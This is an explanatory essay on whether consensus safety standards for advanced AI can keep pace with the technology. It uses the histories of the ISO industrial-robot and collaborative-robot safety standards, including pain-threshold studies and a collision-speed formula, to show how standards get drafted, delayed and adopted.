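# Can consensus safety standards for advanced AI be written fast enough to matter?

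## What is a consensus safety standard, and what would "fast enough" mean?

A consensus safety standard is a technical document that a committee of experts and national bodies has agreed on. It sets out how to design, test or run something so that it does not injure people. Such standards cover lifts, toasters, gas boilers, factory robots and many other products. Most are voluntary when published, but lawmakers, courts and buyers come to rely on them, and after some years a manufacturer may find it hard to sell a machine that does not meet them.

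The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which handles electrical and electronic technology, publish the best-known international standards. Both are based in Geneva, and their members are national bodies, one per country. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe, and independent organisations such as UL in the United States also write standards under formal procedures. Governments and AI companies now look to these organisations for safety standards for advanced AI, but committees have often needed years to agree a text, and AI systems change within months.

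The content of a safety standard depends on how much people already know about the hazard. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2025), in a guide to standard-setting under the EU's AI Act, compare AI with food. A food standard can set a safe limit for lead, in parts per million, that a laboratory can check. They think AI standards will have to describe procedures instead, such as how to judge whether a remaining risk is acceptable and who should do so. The field is too diverse for a single number, and it lacks the decades of experience with settled products needed to set one.

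### What counts as a standard, and as consensus

ISO and IEC's shared vocabulary, *Standardization and related activities* (Guide 2, 2004), defines a standard as a document, based on consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The aim of a standard is "the optimum degree of order in a given context". Roberts and Ziosi quote the definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, and ISO last confirmed the guide as current in 2024.

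Under that definition, neither a safety policy that an AI company writes for itself nor an industry consortium's list of good practices is a standard. Some scholars use the word more broadly and would include both. Speed is a hard problem for standards in the narrow sense, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy in an afternoon.

Guide 2 also defines consensus, and the rulebook for ISO and IEC committees, the Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026), repeats the definition and explains how to apply it. Consensus is general agreement, but it need not be unanimous. It requires that no important part of the interests concerned sustains opposition on a substantial issue, and that the committee has tried to take every party's views into account and reconcile the conflicts.

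Suppose one delegation keeps objecting that a test in the draft costs too much for small firms. The committee's leaders first decide whether the objection comes from an important part of the interests concerned. If it does not, they record it in the minutes and carry on. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed. ISO/IEC says sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", though objectors who lose can appeal.

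Much therefore depends on the chair's judgement. The rules do not list the interests that count, but leave the leadership to decide case by case. Voting rules determine the outcome only when the draft goes to a formal ballot, where the idea of sustained opposition no longer applies.

### One document from proposal to publication

In a hypothetical example, Norway's national standards body wants an international standard on how to safely shut down an AI system that controls a chemical plant.

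It begins with a new work item proposal, which must contain at least an outline of the text. The committee's participating members, the national bodies that have agreed to take an active part rather than only observe, vote on the proposal. The project starts if two-thirds of the members voting approve it and at least four of them (five in a larger committee) also promise experts to do the work.

Those experts write a working draft. When they agree on it, the text goes to the whole committee as a committee draft. The national bodies send in comments, and the committee must answer each one. ISO/IEC treat this as the main chance for national bodies to shape the technical content. Further drafts may follow until the chair judges that there is consensus. If consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote can settle the matter. A committee may also skip the committee draft stage if the experts already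 agree and the quality of the text would not suffer.

The next stage is the draft standard, which ISO calls a draft International Standard (DIS) and IEC a committee draft for vote (CDV). Every national body may now vote, including those outside the committee. If the draft passes and the committee wants no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it and issues a final draft International Standard (FDIS) for one more vote, after which nobody may change the technical content. Under rules that ISO (2026) announced in May and that took effect on 5 October 2026, a project that has not reached this last vote after 36 months is dropped unless it gets a single extension of up to a year.

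The European process at CEN and CENELEC also starts with a proposal and a drafting stage, and its public Enquiry and Formal Vote correspond to the votes on the DIS and FDIS. Here too, according to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, the head of the working group judges whether the experts have reached consensus, and the members' votes later measure it across CEN. From early 2027, under the reforms in CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, CEN and CENELEC will normally publish a standard directly after a successful Enquiry. A committee will need a Formal Vote only if it has made technical changes since the Enquiry.

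ISO members may choose whether to adopt a published international standard as a national one. CEN members, however, must adopt a published European standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, as Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted* explains.

### Documents that need less agreement

Committees can also publish documents other than international standards. They can publish a technical specification (TS) when the subject is still developing, or when they have a text but cannot get it approved as a full standard. A publicly available specification (PAS) meets an urgent market need, and can be the committee's own preliminary text or one adopted from an outside organisation. A technical report contains only information, such as a survey of national practice or the reasoning behind a requirement found elsewhere.

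An example shows how much agreement each needs. Suppose thirty participating members, and no other national bodies, vote on the plant-shutdown document. Twenty-one vote for it and nine vote against. All nine give technical reasons, which a "no" vote needs in order to count.

| Document | Votes needed at the end | Can it set requirements? | How long can it last? | Result of 21 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
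| International standard | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Yes | No fixed limit, with reviews | Rejected |
| Technical specification | Two-thirds of participating members in favour | Yes | No fixed limit, with reviews | Approved |
| Publicly available specification | Simple majority of participating members | Yes | Six years | Approved |
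| Technical report | Simple majority of participating members | No | No fixed limit, with reviews | Approved |

With 21 votes in favour and nine against, the document fails as an international standard, because 30 per cent of the votes are against it and the limit is a quarter. It passes as a TS with one vote to spare, since two-thirds of thirty is twenty. Sixteen votes to fourteen would be enough for a PAS.

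Besides the shorter life of a PAS, the weaker documents have the drawback that committees may publish competing specifications on the same subject, as long as none conflicts with an existing international standard. A company that has invested in following one PAS might see another appear with a different solution.

### How a voluntary document acquires force

The EU has the most elaborate arrangement. An EU safety law sets the required result, for example that the remaining risk of a product must be acceptable, and leaves the engineering to standards. The European Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that names the legal requirements to cover and a delivery date. The standard they write in response is called a harmonised standard. Once they have published it, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal,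 a step called citation.

Citation creates a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities and courts presume a product that follows the cited standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, public authorities would then have to prove that the product does not conform. Using the standard remains voluntary. Pouget and colleagues point out that a company may rely on its own reading of the law instead, but it then gets no presumption.

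A standard can be finished, well regarded and in use, and still not qualify for citation. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the AI Act requires, and asked for a new European standard instead.

National governments can act more directly by naming a standard in a regulation and requiring people to follow it. As Roberts and Ziosi note, this turns a voluntary document into a legal obligation. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, but the exceptions are broad and countries use them, so national rules still diverge.

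Courts can give weight to a standard without legislation. A negligence case usually concerns whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is useful evidence of what careful firms in the trade do. But it seldom settles the case. A firm may lose even though it complied, or may depart from the standard and persuade the court that its own method was just as safe.

Buyers and insurers can also push companies to follow a standard. An insurer can require proof of compliance before it offers cover, or charge more to companies that don't have it. A large customer can refuse suppliers who have no certificate, and where a few such customers dominate a market, the whole supply chain tends to get certified. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI. The same general-purpose model goes to hospitals, banks, schools and software firms, so no single group of buyers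 has much influence over its developer.

### Why safety standards need a push

Firms adopt some standards without outside pressure, because a firm that ignores them mostly hurts itself. Railway companies want a common gauge because a train cannot run from one gauge onto another. Makers of plugs and sockets have a similar reason to agree on a common design.

With safety standards, the firm usually pays for the guard, the test or the delay, while much of the benefit goes to workers, patients or bystanders. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards against harm to others, which economists call an externality, typically need an incentive from regulation, reputation or commerce. They also find little demand so far for AI compatibility standards, like those for railway gauges, because one company's model rarely has to work with another's. Most of the effort has gone into making AI safer or more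 ethical, where firms have the weakest reasons of their own to comply.

The two groups overlap somewhat. A company that sells in twenty countries would rather satisfy one set of safety rules than twenty, and a good international safety standard may offer that. But the fifty standards experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that few organisations adopt international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the exceptions. This is informed opinion, since no public data exist on who uses which standard.

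### Three tests of "fast enough"

A standard is written fast enough if its text exists before the decisions it is meant to guide, its content still fits the technology when it is published, and someone has a reason to follow it.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) instead grades ways of writing AI standards by their responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. Those are qualities of the organisation that writes the standard, whereas the three tests apply to what it produces. The two are connected because people have less reason to follow a standard if the committee left out important parties or got the engineering wrong.

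A standard passes the test of existence only if it appears early enough for companies and buyers to use it. Experts in European working groups may not reveal the contents of a working draft, so a company outside the committee has little to plan with until the Enquiry, and it also needs time to change its products. For the AI Act, Pouget and colleagues thought that providers should ideally have the standards about a year before the legal requirements apply. Buyers can also commit themselves before a standard appears. For example, a standard for the records that an AI system must keep when it recommends drug doses might appear in June and suit the systems then on sale, and the health ministry might make it compulsory for all new purchases. If the country's hospitals had signed ten-year contracts in March for systems that keep no such records, the standard would fail only because it came too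 late.

A standard can also be published in time but cover the wrong thing. Suppose a committee publishes a standard for testing banks' customer-facing chatbots a year before the banks have to choose their systems, and the financial regulator requires them to apply it. The test scores single answers to single questions, but by the time the standard is published, the systems on offer are agents that move money and change account details for hours without supervision. They all pass because the test does not cover actions.

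Developers also need a reason to follow a standard. Suppose a committee writes one under which AI developers report near misses to one another. It comes out before any of them has built a reporting system, and its definitions suit the models they are running. But no law mentions it, and no customer or insurer asks about it. A developer that signed up would be giving its rivals a list of its own failures, so each waits for another to go first.

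## How long did the industrial robot safety standards take, and what held them up?

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that moves along at least three axes, usually to weld, paint or carry parts. General Motors put the first one, the Unimate, to work in a die-casting factory in 1961, according to the American National Standards Institute's article *ISO 10218-1:2025*. In January 1979 a robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, the first recorded death caused by a robot. In July 1981 another robot killed Kenji Urada while he was repairing it at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan. Both men had entered the space where the robot's arm moved.

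The Robotic Industries Association (RIA), the industry's American trade body, published its safety standard, R15.06, in 1986. That was 25 years after the Unimate started work and seven years after Williams died. RIA revised the standard in 1992 and 1999. ISO published its first robot safety standard, ISO 10218, in 1992.

### Ten years, then nearly eight

By 1999 the American and international standards had little in common except their subject. The committee behind the American standard, R15.06, therefore turned to rewriting the ISO standard. Fryman (2012), in *New 2012 Edition of ANSI/RIA R15.06 About to be Approved*, calls the 1999 American edition the "seed" document for the international revision. Jeff Fryman was RIA's director of standards development, and his columns for its members are the best running account of the work.

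The international experts met regularly from 2001, according to the Robotic Industries Association's *New ISO Robot Safety Standards Published!*. They divided the subject into Part 1, on the robot itself, and Part 2, on installing it in a factory. ISO published Part 1 in 2006, then published a revised Part 1 together with Part 2 on 1 July 2011. The next revision began in mid-2017, according to the project dates in *Robotics* for Part 1 and *Robotics* for Part 2, both from DIN, the German standards institute. It ended in February 2025.

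| ISO edition | Work began | Published | Time taken | US adoption | Further time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1, 2006 | 2001 | 2006 | About 5 years | 2007 | About 1 year |
| Parts 1 and 2, 2011 | 2001 | 1 July 2011 | About 10 years | Announced 21 May 2013 | Nearly 23 months |
| Parts 1 and 2, 2025 | 31 May 2017 (Part 2), 14 June 2017 (Part 1) | 5 February 2025 | About 7 years 8 months | 2025 | Less than 11 months |

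American factories waited about twelve years from the first meeting in 2001 for a complete national standard. The experts started with a finished text that American factories were already using. *ANSI/RIA Remains Widely Accepted Standard for Safety* (Fryman, 2005) reported that more than 12,000 copies were in circulation. The experts spent most of the decade reorganising, extending and agreeing on rules that the United States already had.

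Adoption added nearly two years even though the technical content was fixed. The American committee had to decide what to do about older robots that did not meet the 1999 edition, and to add duties for the factories that use robots, which the ISO text left out. It was also working with its Canadian counterpart on a shared text. Control Design's *ANSI/RIA R15.06 in Revision* reported during the drafting that the committee was struggling with how to present the rules for safety-related controls. The standard is labeled 2012, but the Robotic Industries Association's announcement, *New Robot Safety Standard Approved* (2013), is dated 21 May 2013.

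The second adoption went faster. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), which now includes RIA, reproduced both ISO parts in full as R15.06-2025. It left the users' duties for a separate Part 3, which The Robot Report said would follow, so the two finished parts did not have to wait.

### What the committees had to settle

In the revision that began in 2001, the experts first had to decide who was responsible for what. A robot arm ships without a gripper or workpiece, and its maker cannot know whether it will lift car doors beside a walkway or stack boxes behind a fence. The 1999 American edition covered the maker, the installer and the user in one document. Fryman (2010) explains in *Robot Safety Standard to be Revised* that ISO addressed Part 1 solely to the manufacturer. Part 2 went to the integrator, the firm that designs and installs the complete system. One of the fourteen clauses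 in the American text became Part 1, and the other thirteen became Part 2.

The committee also gave up on prescribing every safeguard. When RIA announced the 2011 edition, it said that no industry standard could practically prescribe safeguards for every possible layout. The new text instead required a risk assessment, in which the integrator lists the tasks people will do near the robot, works out how each could hurt them, and chooses protection to match. A locked gate may be enough for a welding cell that a worker enters once a month, but a cell where a worker loads parts every forty seconds needs something else, perhaps a light curtain that stops the arm when a hand crosses it.

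Technology had also advanced. The 1999 edition ruled out "continuous attended operation" because the sensors and controls of the time could not make it safe. The 2011 edition let people back into the production cycle under the name "collaborative operation". It also allowed safety-rated software to limit where the arm could go, which had previously required mechanical stops or external sensors.

The largest job in the revision that began in 2017 was functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. A safety function might stop the arm when someone opens a gate, or limit its speed while a technician programs it. Roberta Nelson Shea (2025) says in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required just a few such functions and the 2025 edition more than twenty. She chaired the ISO working group and is the compliance officer at Universal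 Robots, a robot maker.

The committee found it harder to agree on how reliable those functions had to be. By default, the 2011 edition required a dangerous failure rate between one in a million and one in ten million per hour, and a design in which no single fault could disable the function. In practice, this design usually meant two separate channels. Some members wanted to drop the requirement for duplicate hardware and specify only the result. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a committee member from the chipmaker Analog Devices argues that design errors are a bigger worry than random hardware failures in complex electronics, and that modern chips are far more reliable than the older mechanical parts. He adds that the change will make it easier to put new sensors into robots, which should also benefit his employer.

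The compromise lets a designer omit the duplicate channel if the function's dangerous failure rate is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 258 years of continuous running. A single, well-monitored channel meets that limit if its parts average 62 years before a dangerous failure and its diagnostics catch 90 per cent of such failures. The Analog Devices engineer says agreement took "many years of debate". NSAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2024), from the Irish committee that follows this work, describes a major point that was discussed over three meetings and that an Irish comment helped to resolve in January 2021.

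The 2025 edition also sorts robots into two classes. A draft that Nelson Shea presented in 2022 put a robot in Class I, with much lighter requirements, if it weighed under 10 kg and could not exceed 50 newtons of force or 250 mm per second. The new edition requires a cybersecurity assessment, because an intruder could injure someone by changing a robot's speed limit. It also includes the rules for collaborative applications, which ISO had published separately as a technical specification in 2016, and the contents of two technical reports on grippers and loading stations.

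All this made the documents much longer. In *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011*, Nelson Shea (2022) estimated that Part 1 was roughly twice its old length and Part 2 more than two and a half times, with more "hard" requirements. The committee also reversed the 2011 approach in some places. For example, a manufacturer may no longer use a risk assessment to justify less than the standard specifies for a robot's own safety functions.

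### Why each finish date slipped

Nearly all of the committee members' public forecasts were too early. In Automation World's *New Robot Safety Standards to Spawn Technology Changes*, Nelson Shea expected Part 2 to pass in late 2009. By September 2009 the working group had finished reviewing its technical content, and Fryman (2009), in *International Robot Safety Standard Enters Final Phase of Acceptance*, listed the remaining steps: translation into French, a simultaneous vote by 19 ISO members and the European countries, an editorial review in February 2010, and four to six months for ISO to publish. On that schedule, Part 2 would have been published in the summer of 2010. A year later he expected publication in early 2011, but it came in July 2011, so the "final phase" took 22 months.

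By Fryman's account, the standards took longer partly because their scope grew. While writing Part 2, the experts found things they wanted to change in Part 1, then only three years old, so they reopened it to include "what we wish we had said". In September 2009 the revised Part 1 was not yet out even as a draft International Standard, and ISO later published both parts on the same day. Judging by these dates, Part 2 probably had to wait for Part 1. The meeting schedule may also have limited the group's speed. This is an inference from its record of 25 meetings by August 2010, fewer than three a year.

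The pandemic delayed the next revision. National bodies were due to vote on the first public draft of Part 1 between 3 February and 27 April 2020, according to ISO (2020). NSAI's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that the draft then went on hold for six months, while the group cancelled in-person meetings and moved them online. That October, Nelson Shea's *ISO TC299 WG3 Industrial robotics, Safety* (2020) moved the expected finish from summer 2021 to "maybe" summer 2022. Part 1 had a second public draft in September 2021, and the group submitted final drafts of both parts during 2022.

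By the chair's estimate, the pandemic delayed the standard by about a year. The standard came out three and a half years after the original target, and much of the remaining delay came after the experts had submitted their text.

The best-documented reason for this later delay is European legal review. The 2011 edition was a harmonised standard, and the group wanted the new one to keep that status, so a consultant had to check the drafts against EU machinery law before the final vote. In late September 2022 nobody had assigned one. Nelson Shea blamed unspecified "issues in Europe", and said harmonisation had become harder since 2011 although the legal requirements were the same. She hoped for publication in the second or third quarter of 2023. By May 2023 the hope was for publication at the end of the year, A3's standards director said in *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial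 Safety Standards* (Contreras, 2023).

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2023) lists voting on a final draft from 24 November 2023 to 19 January 2024. On 7 October 2024, ISO (2024) opened a ballot on a second final draft. Neither catalogue entry gives a reason. The Irish committee reports that the group met to resolve the consultant's comments while keeping technical changes small, so the European review is the most likely explanation, though it is unconfirmed. These reviews often found problems with other standards too. According to NSAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), consultants handled 243 review requests between March 2024 and March 2025 and found 198 of the drafts non-compliant.

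The group could have put the international text to a vote without waiting for Europe, but it waited because it wanted to keep one standard for the whole world. Factories in Japan and Brazil therefore waited for a check against European law. The EU did not cite the new edition until 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm. That was 19 months after publication and more than nine years after work began. On 20 January 2027, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive under which the EU cited the standard, and the engineer from Analog Devices already wonders whether the standard needs another update to match.

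There is less evidence for other explanations. *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), by the safety-switch maker IDEC, suggests fast-changing technology and the standard's importance only as possible reasons. The size of the group may also have mattered. It grew from ten countries in 2010 to about 160 members, and attendance sometimes passed fifty, so the organisers had to limit how many people each country sent. Nobody has measured how much time this added.

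In October 2026, ISO introduced a 36-month limit on projects reaching their last vote. The robot safety project began in June 2017, so under that limit its deadline would have been June 2020, or June 2021 with the longest extension. It took over two years longer than even the extended deadline would have allowed.

### What factories used in the meantime

During these revisions, the older edition stayed in force, and committees issued smaller documents to cover what it lacked. In 2005, for example, the American committee was finishing a technical report on programming several robots inside one fenced area. The 1999 edition did not forbid this, but readers could easily take it as discouraging the practice. The report gave official answers to common questions and five worked examples of acceptable safeguards.

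A larger gap opened in 2007, when the United States adopted Part 1 while Part 2 was still in draft. Manufacturers could then sell robots with features that the installation rules did not mention. By February 2008 the committee had decided to produce a report on using the new features alongside the 1999 text (Fryman, *The Year Ahead in Robot Safety*, 2008). *New RIA Technical Report on Robot Safety* (Fryman, 2008) announced the report in August. The community that needed ten years for the full standard produced this usable guidance in about six months. The report, the Robotic Industries Association's *Guidelines for Implementing ANSI/RIA/ISO 10218-1-2007* (2008), had a narrower job than the standard because it only recommended good practice and did not need the agreement of other countries.

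There is little sign that the older editions caused injuries. Nelson Shea gives the example of a safety margin for lifting, which the 2011 edition did not require. Manufacturers had to provide one anyway, because a robot that could not hold its load would not work, and she knows of no case where the omission caused a problem. Robot installations rose sharply between 2011 and 2018, but in German accident insurance figures that she presented in 2022, injuries that kept someone off work for at least three days stayed between 72 and 170 a year over that period, and deaths between zero and two.

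These figures cannot show what a newer standard would have prevented. They stop in 2018, and they do not separate the effect of the standard from the effects of inspectors, training or better machines. Nelson Shea works for a robot maker and led the committee, so she is not a neutral judge of its record. Still, if the 2011 text had failed seriously, the figures should have shown a rise in injuries, and they show none.

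The documented losses from the delay were mostly money and floor space. Case studies that RIA cited in 2011 suggested that software limits on a robot's movement could save about 30 per cent of the floor space and $125,000 per system. Factories that strictly followed the 1999 edition went without those savings.

An old standard could still protect people partly because its main safeguard, a fence with an interlocked gate, did not depend on what the robot could do. Such a fence works about as well around a 2010 robot as around a 1999 one, so the committee's delay was tolerable as long as the robots stayed behind fences.

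### Robots that can fall over

Cutting the power to an ordinary robot arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safe. Humanoid and four-legged robots move around and need active balance control to stay upright, so cutting their power may make them fall on someone nearby.

ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active balancing. In its proposal, ISO said that these robots were already in use and that no ISO safety standard for them existed or was in development. ISO 10218 leaves out hazards from a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that need active balancing, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

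ISO's project on dynamically stable industrial mobile robots had reached the working draft stage by 21 June 2025, according to ISO (2025). The parallel European project began on 9 January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* shows that the committee was reviewing a committee draft by June 2026. Votes by all national bodies were still to come. If work started in mid-2025 and took as long as the first Part 1, the standard would appear around 2030. ISO's new limit, if it applies to this project, would require the final vote by about mid-2028, or a year later with an extension. Because the committee is again seeking European adoption, the legal review that delayed ISO 10218 could delay this standard too.

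The first buyers are therefore already using these robots before the standard is ready, though the proposal gives no figure for how many are in use. Part 1 also covers only the robot itself. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on how to install and use such robots safely, so integrators may again have new machines before they have the matching rules.

The published scope covers balance and movement and does not mention AI. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that existing rules for robots suit neither high autonomy nor machines that keep learning after sale. They want governments to promote industry-led standards as a stopgap, arguing that legislation and international agreements move more slowly. That may be true of a short technical report, but full ISO robot standards have been slow, with the last two revisions taking about ten years and nearly eight.

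## Why did the collaborative robot specification have to wait for measurements?

A collaborative robot, or cobot, works next to people with no fence between them. RIA coined the term in 2003, and the Danish company Universal Robots sold its first model in 2008. Cobots did not fit the existing safety rules, which relied on keeping people and robots apart. According to ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), robot installations traditionally kept operators out of the area while the robot was active. Rules for a fenced robot cover when the gate must lock and how quickly the arm must stop, but a committee writing rules for cobots has to decide how hard a machine may hit a person.

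The ISO document, ISO/TS 15066, is a technical specification that supplements ISO 10218. It was the first international text to give figures for permissible contact between robots and people.

### Four ways to share a space

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 already described four modes of collaborative operation, though only in a few pages. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot halts when a person enters its workspace, for example to load a part. Its motors stay powered while the control system checks that it does not move. In hand guiding, a worker steers the arm by hand. With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before that distance becomes too short.

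The fourth mode, power and force limiting, is the only one in which a working robot may bump into someone. An engineer who chooses it first lists which parts of the robot could touch which parts of the body, and whether the person could move away. A knock from which the person can recoil is a transient contact. A slow, sustained squeeze, such as when the robot traps a hand against a table, is a quasi-static contact. People tolerate a knock much better than a squeeze of the same force.

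The engineer then compares the expected force and pressure with the limits for that part of the body. Pressure needs its own limit because a narrow edge concentrates the force. For the same force, halving the contact area doubles the pressure. If either value is too high, the engineer can slow the robot, pad it or redesign the tool. The robot must also sense a collision and react, usually by stopping or backing away.

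A robot's safety depends on what it handles as well as how strong it is. Even a robot too weak to hurt anyone by itself needs a guard if it handles a knife. Nelson Shea gave this example at a conference, as reported in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016).

### A limit on pain, with no measurements behind it

Under the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, contact in this mode was not supposed to injure anyone, but the committee gave no figure for a safe force. Dave Smith of Honda Canada, a committee member, told Robotiq, a maker of robot grippers, that writing the collaborative sections was "almost like writing science fiction". The products were just arriving, and the committee knew little about them. For the technical specification, the committee adopted the stricter aim that accidental contact should cause neither injury nor pain. It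 therefore needed to know how much force causes pain on each part of the body a robot might hit.

Published research did not provide the measurements the specification needed. Most experiments had covered only a few body regions or very small groups, and work on cadavers and animals typically used blows heavy enough to kill. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, had its research institute search the literature. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the insurers published the resulting limits in October 2009 and revised them in February 2011, intending them only as a guide. KAN (2014), the German commission for occupational safety in standards work, reported that researchers were to validate the limits, and improve them if necessary, before they were included in the harmonised robot standard.

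DGUV also paid the University of Mainz to measure pain directly. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body, three times at each point. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes how the team held each volunteer still with vacuum mattresses and other supports while a machine pressed a small plunger into the skin. The plunger's face was 14 by 14 mm with rounded edges, and its force rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second. (One newton is about the weight of a 100-gram bar of chocolate.) The volunteer pushed a button when the pressure became painful. The tests produced about 9,000 usable measurements.

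People's pain thresholds vary widely, so the committee had to choose a point in the distribution, and it set the pressure limits at the 75th percentile. Since a threshold is the pressure at which pain begins, about three in four volunteers would feel some pain at the limit. This fits poorly with the aim of causing no pain, although pain begins at pressures well below those that cause injury.

DGUV warns that the study's results do not readily apply to people who are ill. The plunger also pressed slowly, as a robot does when it traps a hand, whereas a collision usually starts with a blow. According to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), the committee selected pressure values from the Mainz data but kept the older force limits for blunt contact, which came from the literature. For contacts shorter than half a second, it generally allowed twice the value for a slow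 squeeze. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, consider this doubling consistent with earlier impact experiments.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A force limit is of little use to someone programming a robot, because the programmer sets the robot's speed. ISO links force to speed with a simple collision model, which Zanella and his co-authors derive step by step.

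Suppose the robot has an effective mass m_R and moves at speed v towards a stationary body part of mass m_H. The soft tissue between them acts as a spring of stiffness k. As the tissue compresses, the robot slows and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed. The compression and the force peak at that moment.

Because momentum is conserved, the common speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). Subtracting the energy of motion at that moment from the energy at the start leaves ½μv², where μ is the "reduced mass" of the pair:

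μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The missing energy has gone into the tissue. A spring under force F stores F²/2k, so at the highest permitted force:

½μv² = F²/2k, and therefore v = F / √(μk)

The UR10e, a cobot from Universal Robots, has moving parts of about 30 kg. ISO estimates the effective mass as half the moving mass plus the load, which gives 15 kg for an empty arm. A hand counts as 0.6 kg, so the reduced mass of the arm and hand is 0.58 kg. The hand's stiffness is 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m, and the limit for a brief blow to the back of the hand is 280 N. At that limit, the tissue absorbs about half a joule, and the highest speed at which the arm can hit the hand is 280 / √(0.58 × 75,000), or roughly 1.3 m/s, about walking pace.

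The result depends heavily on whether the hand can move away. If it rests against a tabletop, the collision cannot push it aside, so engineers treat its mass as infinite, and the reduced mass equals the robot's full 15 kg. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, calculated the two lower speeds in this table for the same robot.

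| Position of the hand | Force limit | Mass in the formula | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to move away | 280 N | 0.58 kg | 1.3 m/s |
| Against a surface, first half-second | 280 N | 15 kg | 0.26 m/s |
| Against a surface, after half a second | 140 N | 15 kg | 0.13 m/s |

A robot that has to move at 0.13 m/s is often too slow to be worth buying. Much of the engineering therefore goes into making sure nobody can get trapped.

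### About five and a half years to a provisional text

Experts from 24 countries began work on the specification in 2010. In July 2014 RIA expected publication in late 2014 or early 2015 but admitted that much work remained, according to ISHN's *Robot safety standards move forward* (2014). *Kollaborierende Roboter* (2014), the Mainz team's final report by Muttray, Melia and colleagues, dates from that December. ISO published the specification in February 2016.

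The measurements can therefore explain the wait until the end of 2014, but not the fourteen months that followed. DGUV had let the committee decide how to use the results, and making that decision and approving the text probably took much of the remaining time.

The committee chose a technical specification because it did not yet trust the content enough for a full standard. Lasse Kieffer of Universal Robots told Robotiq that the committee could have made it a standard "if we were extremely certain about the content". Nelson Shea said the technology needed more "gel time". ISO also warned in the introduction that it expected the values for power and force limiting to change in later editions.

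By then cobots had been on sale for more than seven years. German firms could use the insurers' limits from 2009. RIA referred its American readers to a position paper from the German engineering association VDMA that summarised the relevant standards. Honda Canada showed its workers the draft specification to explain why a robot could safely stay powered while they loaded it. Honda did not need the pain data because it was using the monitored stop, in which the robot does not move while a person is near.

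Companies that wanted to allow contact had less guidance. Elena Dominguez of the safety firm Pilz told Robotiq that it was hard to know whether a system satisfied ISO 10218. Fryman said that firms had copied the idea of collaboration with "maybe very inappropriate solutions". Neither said how many such installations there were or how many injuries, if any, they caused, so the harm done by the wait is unknown.

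### Testing the formula

Since 2016, researchers have tested both the formula and the limits that go into it. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that ISO/TS 15066 defines the two types of contact in conflicting ways. Under one definition, a contact is quasi-static if the person cannot move away, while under another it must also last for an extended time. Many cobots back off within a fraction of a second, so a brief blow to a trapped hand meets the first definition but not the second.

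An engineer who treats that blow as transient might use the 0.6 kg mass of a free hand. On this reading, Kirschner and colleagues list permitted speeds of 1.25 to 1.29 m/s for the four robots they tested, slightly lower than the formula gives with their own inputs. They did not run the robots that fast against a fixed measuring device because they expected forces above its limit of 500 N. They tested the cautious reading, which treats the hand's mass as infinite, at speeds of 0.28 to 0.40 m/s. One robot still struck with 427 N at a speed that should have kept the force within 280 N. They concluded that engineers should not use the formula to predict forces on a trapped hand. For contact with the back, the formula mostly predicted more force than they measured.

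Svarny and colleagues made 2,250 collision measurements with three robots, with and without a soft protective skin. In some set-ups, a robot could move up to four times as fast as ISO's formula allowed and still meet the force limit. Some of the team worked for the company that supplied the skin, but the result agrees with Kirschner's on the main point, that the formula can be wrong in either direction and that engineers have to measure the actual robot where it will be used.

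Kirschner's team estimated that measuring three contact points for two body parts takes more than five hours, and the integrator has to repeat the measurements whenever the installation changes. In November 2023, nearly eight years after it published the limits, ISO published a separate Publicly Available Specification (PAS) on how to measure contact forces and pressures.

### Testing the limits

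The limits were also uncertain. DGUV and Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation studied 112 people to check the limits, and had results by 2021. The researchers described most of the 2016 limits as preliminary because they came from unverified data in the literature.

The team tested 28 of the 29 body locations, because doctors ruled out the neck muscle, which lies close to vital nerves. One machine squeezed the body slowly, much as in Mainz. For blows, the team swung a weighted pendulum at the volunteer, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". They used both the square plunger from Mainz and a foam disc 30 mm across, to represent blunt contact. Funding was irregular, so they worked in five phases with different groups. Most locations had about 40 volunteers for each type of blunt contact.

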